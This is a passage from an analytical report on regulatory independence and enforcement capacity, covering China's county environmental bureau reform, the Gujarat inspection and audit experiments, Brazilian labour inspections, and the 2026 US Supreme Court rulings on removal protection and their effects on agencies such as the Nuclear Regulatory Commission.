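The larger figure is also hard to reconcile with the sources of the pollution. County inspectors police factories, not cars, stoves or dust storms. If factories caused half of the pollution measured by the index, they would have had to cut their emissions by about half within six months. In India, by comparison, fitting catalytic converters to vehicles reduced particulate pollution by 19 per cent over five years, according to a study that Li and colleagues cite. An average of 4 to 7 per cent is the safer estimate,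 which would still be a worthwhile gain from an administrative change.

The most relevant evidence on durable compliance comes from an extension that followed counties for two years after the reform, using readings from 2020 and 2021. The air in reformed counties was still significantly cleaner at the end. Two years is longer than most follow-ups in this field, but the period overlapped with the pandemic. Li and colleagues adjusted for Covid deaths in each city, which is a weak measure of disruption in China because lockdowns closed factories even in places with few deaths. Counties that had not reformed by the end of 2019 were doing so in 2020 and 2021, so the comparison group was no longer entirely unreformed.

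### Signs that the county had been the problem

If the reform worked by freeing inspectors from county control, its effect should have been largest where that control was strongest. Li and colleagues tested this using six indicators of county control. For each indicator, they split the counties into two groups and estimated the reform's effect in each.

The air improved more in counties where the mayor came from the area, where the mayor had worked in the county for longer than the median of 33 months, and where mayors had changed less often. It also improved more where auditors had found a larger share of questionable spending and where more of the polluting firms were state-owned.

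The sixth indicator is the most convincing because it predicted a weaker effect. Some polluters answer to provincial or national authorities, whose influence extends beyond the county. Where such firms made up a large share of the polluters, the reform had little effect. There is no obvious reason why a national campaign against smog would have left out those counties, though the firms there may simply have been cleaner already. None of these groups of counties is random. A county with a long-serving local mayor, for example, probably differs from its neighbours in other ways, including its industries.

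Bureaus also issued penalties more often after the reform. On an average day in the data, a county bureau had about a 2.5 per cent chance of issuing any environmental penalty, and that chance was 3.6 percentage points higher 24 weeks after the reform. Penalty records were missing for over a third of the counties. The air got cleaner at the same time, which suggests that firms polluted less rather than just receiving more fines. County governments began buying more environmental goods and services after they lost control of the inspectors.

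### Better inspections or more of them?

A separate team studied 271 cities from 2015 to 2018 and reached a similar conclusion using officially reported emissions and the number of investigations that ended in punishment. Cities in provinces that had started the reform reported about 3 per cent less air pollution on a combined index. Sulphur dioxide fell by around 9,000 tonnes per city, roughly 35 per cent of its 2016 level. Industrial dust also fell, but the change was not quite statistically significant.

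The number of investigations didn't rise after the reform, but each extra air pollution case in a city was now associated with about 700 tonnes less sulphur dioxide. Before the reform, an extra case had no measurable effect on emissions. The researchers concluded that the reform had reduced capture by local elites but had not achieved the government's other aim of giving inspectors more resources.

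Their interviews with officials in five provinces explain why the resources never came:

- County offices were no longer separate legal bodies, so their decisions needed the city's approval. Some officials in Hebei spent at least a day a week travelling to the city to get documents stamped, and sometimes had to go back because the person with the stamp was out.
- Cities set higher qualifications for their civil servants than counties do. Many county inspectors didn't meet them and stayed on the county's payroll while working for the city, and the county saw little reason to support them.
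- Inspectors could no longer expect promotion to other county departments, which left them with far fewer jobs to aim for.
- They still needed help from those departments but had lost their standing with them. One official in Zhejiang complained of having moved from the front row at county meetings to the third, next to the local branches of state-owned companies.

The payroll problem matters most for insulation because counties that kept paying inspectors' salaries retained a source of influence over them that the reform was supposed to remove.

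These findings are hard to reconcile with the others. Li and colleagues saw faster results under richer city bureaus, which suggests that money did matter, and Xu and colleagues found about 17 per cent more penalty cases and slightly more environmental staff after the reform. Record-keeping may explain some of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues counted cases issued by city departments, and once a county office needs the city's authority for a penalty, the same case may appear under the city's name. The count could then rise without any extra enforcement. The teams also covered different years, and in the 271-city data the reform had very little time to deliver new resources.

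The 271-city study has a more serious weakness in how it dates the reform. It treats a city as reformed from the year its province published a plan, and for 98 of its 109 reformed cities that was 2018, the last year in the main analysis. Many county bureaus in those provinces had probably not left county control by the end of that year. Some of the 35 per cent fall in sulphur dioxide may therefore be due to inspectors and firms anticipating the reform, or to other policies. Adding data for 2019 left the findings unchanged, which eases this concern a little.

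| Study | Outcome | Reform dated from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, stacked | AQI after 24 weeks | New sign at the county bureau | 25.1% lower |
| Li and colleagues, conventional | AQI, average over two years | New sign at the county bureau | 7% lower |
| Chen and colleagues | Air pollution, average over about two years | Province's schedule | 4.1% lower |
| 271 cities | Reported sulphur dioxide, mostly the first year | Province's plan | About 35% lower |

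All four estimates have the same sign, but their sizes differ so much that it would be unwise to use any one of them to predict the effect of a similar reform elsewhere.

### Distance and local knowledge

Moving environmental bureaus from county to city control puts their supervisors further from the factories. Air quality improved less where the county government was far from the city government and where fewer people had broadband. Li and colleagues used broadband access as a rough measure of how easily information reached the city. They interpret these results as a drawback of centralising, since a city bureau supervises more offices and has less information about each place.

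Even governments counted as "far apart" in this sample could be close, since the median distance between county and city governments was only 4.9 kilometres. The national monitoring sites follow population, so the 592 counties include many urban districts whose offices are practically across town from the city's. Remote counties, where an inspector may spend a day getting a document stamped, are mostly missing. The average benefit across all 2,846 counties is probably smaller than the published figures.

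City control can also help with pollution that crosses county borders. A county government gains by tolerating a factory near its border, because the jobs and taxes mostly stay in the county while some of the smoke drifts out. A city bureau responsible for both sides of the border doesn't gain in this way. Xu and colleagues report that Han and Tian (2022) found the reform cut firms' sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 per cent, with stronger effects near county borders. This offers an explanation for cleaner air that doesn't depend on inspectors having been corrupt or frightened. The interviews in five provinces weaken that explanation somewhat, because city bureaus weren't yet moving staff between counties to deal with shared pollution.

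### What factories did and what officials reported

Firms' emissions are a more direct measure of compliance than air quality, though still an indirect one. Du, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Cutting ties with local bureaucrats*, matched the date of each county's reform to emissions data for individual firms. Firms polluted significantly less after the reform, mainly because they produced less and used cleaner processes.

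A firm that cuts output can increase production again as soon as orders pick up or inspectors lose interest. A cleaner process is harder to undo, particularly if the firm has replaced its machinery, and unlike a scrubber on a chimney, it may cost nothing extra to run. If most of the reduction in pollution came from lower output, the improvement depends on continued pressure and on the state of the market. The lost production would also help explain why a county that depends on its factories would object.

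Local governments could also falsify pollution readings to look clean. Xu and colleagues measured this by comparing month-to-month changes in official figures for PM2.5, the finest particles that monitors usually track, with changes in satellite estimates for the same cities from 2014 to 2020. In 2015 the official figures improved much more than the satellite estimates, but by 2019 the two were close.

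The reform itself narrowed the gap by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, which is small relative to the gap's standard deviation of 30 points. The estimate is about 5 points if the reform is dated from the day the province took over a city's monitoring centre. This suggests that provincial control of the instruments had a larger effect than the change in who ran the inspectors, but the two changes were introduced together and the data cannot reliably separate them.

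The reform reduced manipulation less where local governments were under more pressure to grow. The estimated effect shrinks as the growth target rises and disappears at a target of about 9.7 per cent a year, compared with an average target of 8.4 per cent. Manipulation fell more in cities where people searched the internet more often for "haze" or "PM2.5", perhaps because a false reading is harder to get away with when residents are paying attention.

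If officials understated pollution before the reform and reported it more honestly afterwards, official data would hide some of the true improvement. Estimates in the other studies that rely on such data would then understate the reduction in pollution. This is less of a concern for Li and colleagues' study, because the stations it uses send readings automatically to a national centre.

### Temporary inspections from Beijing

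While China was transferring control of the bureaus, it also used a very different kind of enforcement, *central environmental inspections*, in which teams from Beijing examine how provincial governments handle pollution. The first team went to Hebei, the province around Beijing, in 2015, and teams then visited the other provinces in turn, typically for about a month. Since 2014, the environment ministry has also summoned city leaders for formal talks about missed targets.

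These tools give local leaders a strong reason to act quickly, but they don't change the everyday powers of the county or city. In the earlier example of a factory that already has a scrubber, the owner leaves it on only if the yearly chance of being caught is above 5 per cent. The chance is easily that high while a central team is in the province. Once the team has left and a friendly county bureau is back in charge, the chance may fall below 5 per cent, and the owner can switch the scrubber off the same week. Vertical management is meant to strengthen enforcement in the months between visits.

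Some clean-ups prompted by inspections may not have lasted. In 2018 central teams returned to 20 provinces, and the ministry publicised cases in which local officials had faked the corrections ordered on the first visit or done as little as possible. Because the ministry chose which cases to publicise, they don't show how common the problem was or how far pollution rebounded.

Xu and colleagues analysed both policies together and found that central inspections were associated with a fall in data manipulation more than twice as large as the reform's (12.7 points against 5.6). The inspection figure is an average, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Li and colleagues' result held after they allowed for inspections and talks, so the improvement in air quality doesn't seem to be a by-product of the inspection teams' visits.

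Each approach may also depend on the other. A city bureau that answers to growth-minded leaders has a reason to keep its county branches active if a central team might return. The central team stays for a month, so it relies on others to check whether the scrubbers are on during the other eleven months.

### Freed from the county by tighter control from above

The county bureaus did not become independent agencies. Their officials have no fixed terms or protection against dismissal without cause, and nothing stops their new superiors outside the county government from telling an inspector to leave a particular factory alone.

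A case from Anhui illustrates the new pressure. After a fire at a petroleum additive company in Quanjiao county in 2024, polluted water ran into a tributary of the Yangtze and killed large numbers of fish. The investigators came from the province. China Daily's *County officials sacked for river pollution* reports that the authorities removed the county's Party secretary and its environment chief. Officials in Guzhen had earlier lost their posts for inspecting a factory too often. An environment chief who can lose the job over a spill has good reason to inspect, but also to hide a small spill from superiors.

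The dismissal of the Party secretary also bears on an old objection to centralising. Chinese law makes local governments responsible for local environmental quality, and Dialogue Earth asks how they can be accountable for something they no longer control. County leaders still decide which industries to attract and where to put them, so there is some reason to hold them responsible. But now that the county has lost its bureau, it can blame a factory's pollution on poor inspection by the city, while the city can blame the county's decision to attract the factory.

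The reform makes it harder for a county to call off enforcement against firms, but it does not stop the central government from doing so. From 2016 to 2021 the central government wanted cleaner air, so a bureau that obeyed its superiors enforced the rules. If the central government came to care more about output, the same chain of command would pass that priority to every county at once. The structure can also be reversed, as happened with drug regulators, whom China put under vertical management in 1998 and had returned to local control by 2008. Every study described here covers years in which the central government favoured enforcement, so none of them tests whether compliance would survive a change in its priorities.

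The findings also provide little direct evidence about sector ministries. Like a sector ministry, a county government wants production and pays the inspectors, and the gains from ending county control are the best quantitative support so far for the idea that this arrangement weakens enforcement. But a county has many other concerns, including the health of residents who breathe the smoke, and the city, province and ministry above it were ready to take over the inspectors. A national regulator leaving a national ministry has no supportive higher authority to move to, so it has to rely on courts, parliament and its own statute.

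## What technical staff add to inspection and compliance

Inspectors who no longer answer to a county or a ministry can act on the violations they find, but they still have to detect them. Staff have to choose which plants to visit, measure emissions, judge the owners' excuses, say what needs fixing, defend that decision if the firm goes to court, and return to check the repair. Any of these steps can fail for lack of skill, which Koop and Hanretty's head counts of competition authorities' staff could not measure.

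### Choosing which plant to visit

Most regulators can visit only a small share of the firms they oversee. Brazil had about 3,000 labour inspectors for 2.7 million registered firms, as Pires reported in *Promoting sustainable compliance* (2008). Inspectors there reach about 5 per cent of formal workplaces a year and cite over a third of those for violations, according to *When the Inspector Knocks at the Door* (2025).

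In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the obvious remedy, more frequent inspections, in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India whose Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. For two years, the board made extra inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 of these plants, so that they were inspected about twice as often as the other half. The board's staff still chose where to make their usual inspections.

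The extra visits produced many more citations but changed little else. The board was no more likely to identify these plants as extreme polluters, or to impose costly penalties on them, than it was for the other plants. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

The way the board responds to violations explains much of this. It threatens closure or cuts off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases when its inspectors find a reading less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when the reading is above ten times the limit. An inspection therefore poses little threat to an ordinary offender, and random visits mostly reach plants that are far from the worst.

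Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the board chooses which plants to inspect. Half the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In the model's simulations, inspections that the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Choosing helps because it concentrates visits on the dirtiest plants. If, hypothetically, 10 of 100 plants are dirty enough to risk closure, inspectors who visit 50 plants at random will reach about 5 of the 10, but inspectors who know which 10 they are can use the same 50 visits to inspect each of them five times.

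The threefold figure comes from a simulation and depends on inspectors using their freedom to look for pollution. A county government that wants to protect a factory can use the same freedom to keep inspectors away, which choosing plants at random would prevent. A regulator probably needs to let inspectors choose most visits and assign a few at random to check how well they are choosing. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat board had poor information about plants' pollution, so it had room to improve.

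Random inspections did more in the United States. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, they led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the following five years, according to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. The paper also estimates that inspectors could have prevented 66 per cent more injuries at no extra cost by first visiting the workplaces where machine learning predicted the most benefit. Nobody has shown that this would work in the field, but it suggests that data analysts could supply some of the skill needed to choose sites.

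### Measuring what the plant emits

Regulators often rely on measurements taken by others. In 1996, after ordinary inspections had failed, the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report pollution readings to the state pollution board. The auditors had strong formal qualifications. Each team had four members with degrees in subjects such as chemical engineering, and the board recertified the teams every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report.

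But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

In a second experiment, which ran alongside the first, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years:

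- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges took a random fifth of the readings again, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

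The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for dust from boilers, but 59 per cent of the repeat measurements were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit. The table covers all the pollutants.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
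| How far auditors understated pollution (standard deviations) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Pollution about six months after the last audit | Comparison group | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Readings within the limit at that time | 57% | 60% |

Some audit firms worked under both the reformed and unreformed systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with reformed audits. The firms had the same expertise under both systems, so a lack of training can't explain why they under-reported pollution at the other plants.

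The effect on the plants is less impressive. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, as expected, since those are the ones the board punishes. The share of readings within the limit rose by three points, which could easily be chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average fall in pollution, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. They still tentatively estimate a benefit of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. The experiment is good evidence that honest measurement can reduce pollution, though it only weakly supports the claim that it brings plants into compliance.

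The reform increased both independence and capacity, so its results can't be credited to independence alone. The higher fee paid for sampling that auditors had been skipping, and the sample was too small to test each part of the reform separately. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that money mattered too. The college engineers could detect false readings only because they knew how to measure pollution accurately. The reform also made the auditors independent of the plants, which is different from making the board independent of politicians.

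Six months is a short period for testing whether the improvement lasted. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Excuses, repairs and appeals

When an inspector finds a violation, the firm usually explains why it can't comply, and some of what it says may be true. An inspector who doesn't know the trade has little basis for judging which parts are true.

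Until the late 1990s, an average of six people a year died in accidents at the fireworks factories around Santo Antônio do Monte, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The owners considered this a normal risk of the business. Labour inspectors arrived in 1998, found every firm in violation and fined them heavily. The owners then objected to the rules one by one, pointing out that the antistatic boots the inspectors wanted were not sold in Brazil and that people running from an explosion don't read evacuation signs. The inspectors studied how the factories worked and reconsidered these requirements.

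They made no concessions on the explosives. A chemical engineer from Fundacentro, the government's research institute for workplace safety, helped the firms replace potassium chlorate with the safer potassium perchlorate and adjust their recipes to maintain quality. About 90 per cent of the firms signed a binding agreement with a timetable that depended on their size. By 2005 deaths averaged one a year, and all the owners Pires interviewed said the new chemical was a key reason and had not raised costs much.

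Car-parts makers around Belo Horizonte had a more serious excuse. Their punch presses, which stamp parts out of sheet metal, sometimes cut off workers' fingers. Guards for the presses cost about $300 per machine but reduced output by 15 to 30 per cent. Nine inspectors formed a team with a prosecutor and Fundacentro researchers, and searched manufacturers' catalogues for guards that would slow the work less. They invited 120 firms to a workshop and told them exactly what to install.

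A few months later, 98 per cent of those firms still had unprotected machines. The inspectors then shut down about 400 machines at 59 firms. The firms fixed about 70 per cent of them, some within a week, so compliance was less difficult than they had claimed. Recorded accidents in the industry were 66 per cent lower in 2003 than in 2001. The inspectors used their expertise to show firms how to comply, but they needed the shutdowns to make them do it.

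The team also standardised its procedures, because firms could use any inconsistency against the inspectors in court. Consistency matters more once a regulator is insulated, because a firm that wants to escape a decision then has to persuade a judge instead of a minister.

Carnival companies in Salvador, in the Brazilian state of Bahia, hire tens of thousands of people each year to hold the ropes that separate paying customers from the crowd. When labour inspectors fined the companies for hiring these workers informally, many companies went to court, and in 2007 the court upheld the fines. This made the inspectors' later threats more believable. The inspectors had also found that ordinary employment law didn't suit a job lasting a few days. They spent three months with the companies and the workers' representatives and wrote a standard short contract, which about 25,000 workers a year then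 signed.

### Whether firms keep complying

Pires compared 24 cases, including the fireworks and carnival ones, using 93 interviews, observation and archives. He sorted the cases by what the inspectors did and what followed.

| What inspectors used | Lasting compliance | Compliance without a reason to continue | No compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and technical or legal help | 7 | 1 | 0 |
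| Sanctions only | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Help only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Inspectors in Bahia tried to reduce informal farm labour by combining several databases to predict when farms would need harvest workers, and visiting at the peak. They forced farmers to register more workers than inspectors in any other state did. But the inspector in charge admitted to Pires that the same farmers were hiring informally again every year.

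The Bahia inspectors would have looked very successful if judged only by registrations. Inspectors in Minas Gerais fined farmers just as heavily, but they also worked with lawyers on a cheaper legal way to hire. They adapted the consortium, an idea from another state, in which a group of farmers jointly employs workers and shares the paperwork and costs. By 2001 Brazil had 103 consortia with about 65,000 workers.

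The table overstates the case for combining sanctions with help. Pires counts compliance as lasting when inspectors have created a technical or legal solution that gives firms a reason to continue, so his measure of the outcome already includes some of the help that is supposed to explain it. He also picked the cases for their variety, not as a representative sample, and inspectors may offer help mainly in industries where a fix is available. The fireworks case is better evidence because deaths stayed down for several years, and a death count doesn't depend on how a researcher defines success.

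The cases also can't show what professional recruitment achieves, because the inspectors who failed were recruited in the same way as those who succeeded. Since the late 1980s, Brazil has hired labour inspectors by competitive exam, and their job is among the best paid in the executive branch. A computer system compares each inspector's results with planned goals but leaves inspectors much freedom over methods, which may explain why their methods varied so much. They all work for the labour ministry, so inspectors can get results inside a ministry, at least one that isn't responsible for the growth of the industries they inspect.

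Compliance can also shrink firms, and they will complain about this to their ministry. Lira, Freguglia and colleagues (2025) estimate that a Brazilian labour inspection reduces a workplace's employment by about 8 per cent within three years, mainly because the workplace hires fewer people. Even firms that escaped a penalty shrank, although workers at inspected workplaces were no less likely to have a job in the long run.

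A cheaper way to comply should make enforcement easier to sustain. In *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (2010), Hanna and Oliva found that plants in the United States cut their air emissions by an average of 15 per cent after an inspection, and that the response was stronger in industries where cleaning up is cheap. They compared industries whose costs already differed, so it is only a guess that a plant would respond more strongly if an inspector found it a cheaper method.

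### Inspectors who come from industry and go back to it

Hiring technical experts can undermine a regulator's insulation, because people who understand oil wells have usually learned about them at an oil company. They bring friendships in the industry as well as knowledge, as happened at the Lake Charles office of the Minerals Management Service, the former US offshore regulator. They may also leave the regulator to return to the industry.

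In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Interior Department was struggling to hire and keep oil and gas engineers and inspectors, largely because companies paid more and hired faster. At one of the department's bureaus, more than 20 per cent of petroleum engineers left in 2012, over twice the average rate for the federal government. By the time of the report, Congress had let the department pay key staff up to 25 per cent more. A regulator of AI developers would also have to compete with companies for specialists.

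Better pay helps to keep staff but may not keep them honest unless someone checks their work. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

An inspector who hopes for a job in industry might go easy on a possible employer, or she might enforce the rules strictly to show her skill. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) examined the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. On average, those who later left for private law firms had been the more aggressive enforcers, though those who joined firms that defend clients against the commission showed some signs of leniency. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

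The difference may arise because a lawyer's court cases are public, so future employers can see good work, whereas hardly anyone notices a generous patent decision. Safety inspections seem closer to patents in this respect. If an inspector records a serious leak as a minor one, the firm knows but the public usually doesn't. Neither study covers safety inspectors, though, so there is little direct evidence for this worry.

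Governments have tried several remedies:

- After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the interim US offshore regulator barred inspectors hired from industry from inspecting their former employers for two years. This does little about friends at other companies.
- Japan restricts staff of its nuclear regulator from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The rule protects them from the pull of a career in the ministry, but does nothing about jobs in the industry.
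- Brazil recruits inspectors by exam, which doesn't require a career in the industry they will inspect. These inspectors have to learn each trade from the beginning, and in the fireworks and car-parts cases they borrowed specialists from a public institute.

The Gujarat audits dealt with a different dependence, on data that the industry pays for. The engineers who repeated the measurements came from colleges that never audited this class of plant, so they had no customers among those plants to lose. Using such engineers seems more practical than looking for experts with no ties to industry at all, provided the regulator can pay for a second set of measurements.

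### When skill or insulation was missing

In Gujarat, the ordinary auditors had technical degrees but depended on the plants for work, and 29 per cent of their readings falsely showed compliance. In the same years, a draw that no firm or official could influence decided which plants got extra inspections. It did not take into account which plants were dirty, and the visits achieved little.

Expert staff can also be powerless inside a formally independent agency. Engineers wanted the Davis-Besse reactor shut, but more expertise would not have helped them unless their superiors had been willing to act on it. At Hamaoka, by contrast, the Japanese regulator was independent enough to reject the application but missed the false earthquake data.

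An inspectorate's records can give reformers some idea of what it lacks. If inspectors keep reporting the same dangerous plants and nobody acts, the inspectorate probably needs protection more than training. If it issues many citations but the worst violations are discovered through accidents or whistleblowers, independence alone is unlikely to help, and the money would be better spent on engineers and repeat measurements.

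## When governments take insulation back

Engineers and legal protection help a regulator only while governments leave them in place. A government that finds a regulator inconvenient can take back its insulation in five main ways, and several of them need no new law:

- Dismissing its leaders. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out the chairman of the competition authority because they thought he was doing too little for economic growth.
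- Cutting its budget or staff. A hiring freeze takes effect at once, while an experienced reactor engineer takes years to replace.
- Adding a duty to promote growth. Since 2017 many British regulators, including the Environment Agency, have had to consider the desirability of economic growth when they make decisions. The government extended the duty to the energy, water and telecoms regulators in 2024.
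- Moving decisions to another body. The regulator keeps its statute and its experts, but firms can get permission elsewhere.
- Merging or abolishing it, as the US Interior Department did by order with its two offshore bureaus.

A growth duty partly restores the dual mandate, although it looks the mildest of these measures because the regulator keeps its leaders and powers. It also gives a firm facing an expensive order a new argument to use in court.

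### The drift back towards ministries

Many European governments have recently moved work from separate agencies back into ministries. *Organisation of public administration* (2021), a paper from the joint OECD and European Union programme SIGMA, attributes this to disappointment with the "agency fever" of the 1980s and 1990s and to spending cuts after the 2008 financial crisis. There was little evidence that separate agencies had made government more efficient, and ministries had found it harder to coordinate policy.

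Starting in 2010, Britain reviewed more than 900 public bodies. Within five years it had abolished 190 and merged another 165 into fewer than 70, and it reported £3 billion in administrative savings. It decided that ministers should create new arm's-length bodies only as "a last resort". Ireland cut almost 200 bodies.

Most of these bodies were not safety regulators, and the OECD paper says that regulators in particular need to stay at arm's length from ministries. It counts organisations and savings, so it doesn't show whether any firm complied less. Merging regulators doesn't necessarily make them less independent. In 1999, Croatia moved the work of 12 specialised inspectorates out of four ministries and into one State Inspectorate.

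The paper also cites research finding that where ministries lack proper ways to oversee agencies, politicians tend to regain control through patronage and frequent restructuring. A regulator may therefore be more likely to lose its insulation if it is not accountable to anyone.

### The end of for-cause protection at most US agencies

American regulators lost much of their legal protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

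The FTC has five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. By statute, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. A lower court ruled for her under *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld this protection for FTC commissioners.

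Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority, argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who can't carry out the laws alone and needs officers to act for him. The president, he argued, can answer to voters for what those officers do only if he can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates firms, judges some cases itself and sues in court. The majority considered all of this executive work, so it concluded that the president must be able to remove the agency's commissioners at will. The 1935 decision had called these functions "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The Court rejected that description and overruled what was left of the precedent.

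Roberts also doubted that for-cause protection takes politics out of regulation. He quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, argued that an agency insulated from the president tends to come under more influence from Congress. This is a fair point about American agencies, because Congress controls their budgets. It is weaker as a case for presidential control, because a congressional committee can't dismiss a commissioner over a vote it dislikes.

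Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied in dissent that the Constitution doesn't address removal and leaves the question to Congress and the president. For over 90 years they had answered it by creating dozens of agencies on the FTC's model. Sotomayor argued that a regulator's other protections don't work without protection from removal. A president can get around a limit on party membership by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that only Republicans remained on the FTC after the dismissals.

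She added that firms had "organized their affairs" on the understanding that some decisions would depend on expertise and law, not only on political favour. The majority answered that the public's interest in knowing whom to blame matters more. Whether firms comply more under independent commissions was not the legal question, and neither side offered evidence on it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that the agencies' powers had not disappeared and now belonged in effect to the president. A business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency only to face a new rule from a second and a prosecution by a third. He also thought the change would be hard to undo, because a president can veto any bill that takes the powers back. Losing insulation could therefore make enforcement harsher for some firms and more lenient for others, and a firm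 might do better to please the White House than to meet the standard.

Within two weeks of the ruling, the White House cited it in dismissing two Democrats from the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems (Erickson and Banco, 2026, *Trump fires Election Assistance Commission members ahead of midterms*). A Republican member resigned at the same time, leaving the commission with no members. The Supreme Court later declined to review the dismissal of a member of the National Labor Relations Board, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*.

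It is too early to say whether firms are complying less, but some lawyers are already telling them to expect less continuity in regulation. DLA Piper suggests in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) that clients consider strategies for a regulator whose priorities may shift with each administration. Gibson Dunn expects more volatile policy in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). If firms believe this, they will expect enforcement to lapse sooner and have less reason to buy expensive equipment to comply.

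### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court left for-cause protection in place at the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over an allegation, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history.

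The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her case continued. It held that she was entitled to see the evidence and respond before any dismissal. It also set a "substantial threshold" for cause. The alleged misconduct must show that she is unfit for the job, and must not be an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable. Otherwise, Roberts wrote, governors would know that any misstep could become a pretext, which would affect how they voted. The bank would then lose some of its actual independence even if no president dismissed anyone.

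The same worry applies to a nuclear commissioner deciding whether to close a plant, but the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently mainly for historical reasons. In 1791 the first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and the Court saw the Federal Reserve as its successor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far, and suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents for other agencies. A safety regulator will struggle to find one, because reactor licensing did not exist then.

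Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The exception is also not fully secure, because it comes from an interim decision with a one-vote majority, in a case where the government had not challenged the constitutionality of the bank's protection. The lower courts still have to decide whether the president has cause to remove Cook.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

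Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress had created to separate reactor safety from the promotion of nuclear power, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics of the ruling feared the same. But Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, in June 2025, a year before the ruling, without giving a cause that the statute recognises. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned the following month.

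In 2024 Congress moved the NRC's purpose a little closer to promoting nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act made the agency rewrite its mission statement to say that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14300 went much further. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, ordered a rewrite of the NRC's rules and required the agency to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. It also told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer.

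A companion order directed the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, to authorise test reactors outside its laboratories without an NRC licence. In 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies reuse data from such projects, and from military ones, when they apply for a commercial licence. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, opponents objected that some of the data might be classified and that those departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added a passage to the rule saying that safety standards had not changed. The written standards may be the same, but a reviewer who gets a finished analysis from another department, with a deadline approaching, has less opportunity and less reason to redo it.

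The NRC also lost staff. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinionated account that defends the changes, cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The NRC's workforce fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, as about 740 people left and only 270 joined. Nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations, and the NRC dismissed just four people. A federal freeze had stalled hiring, but by spring 2026 the NRC was again hiring more people than it lost. The White House's 2027 budget proposes to cut nearly 200 more posts.

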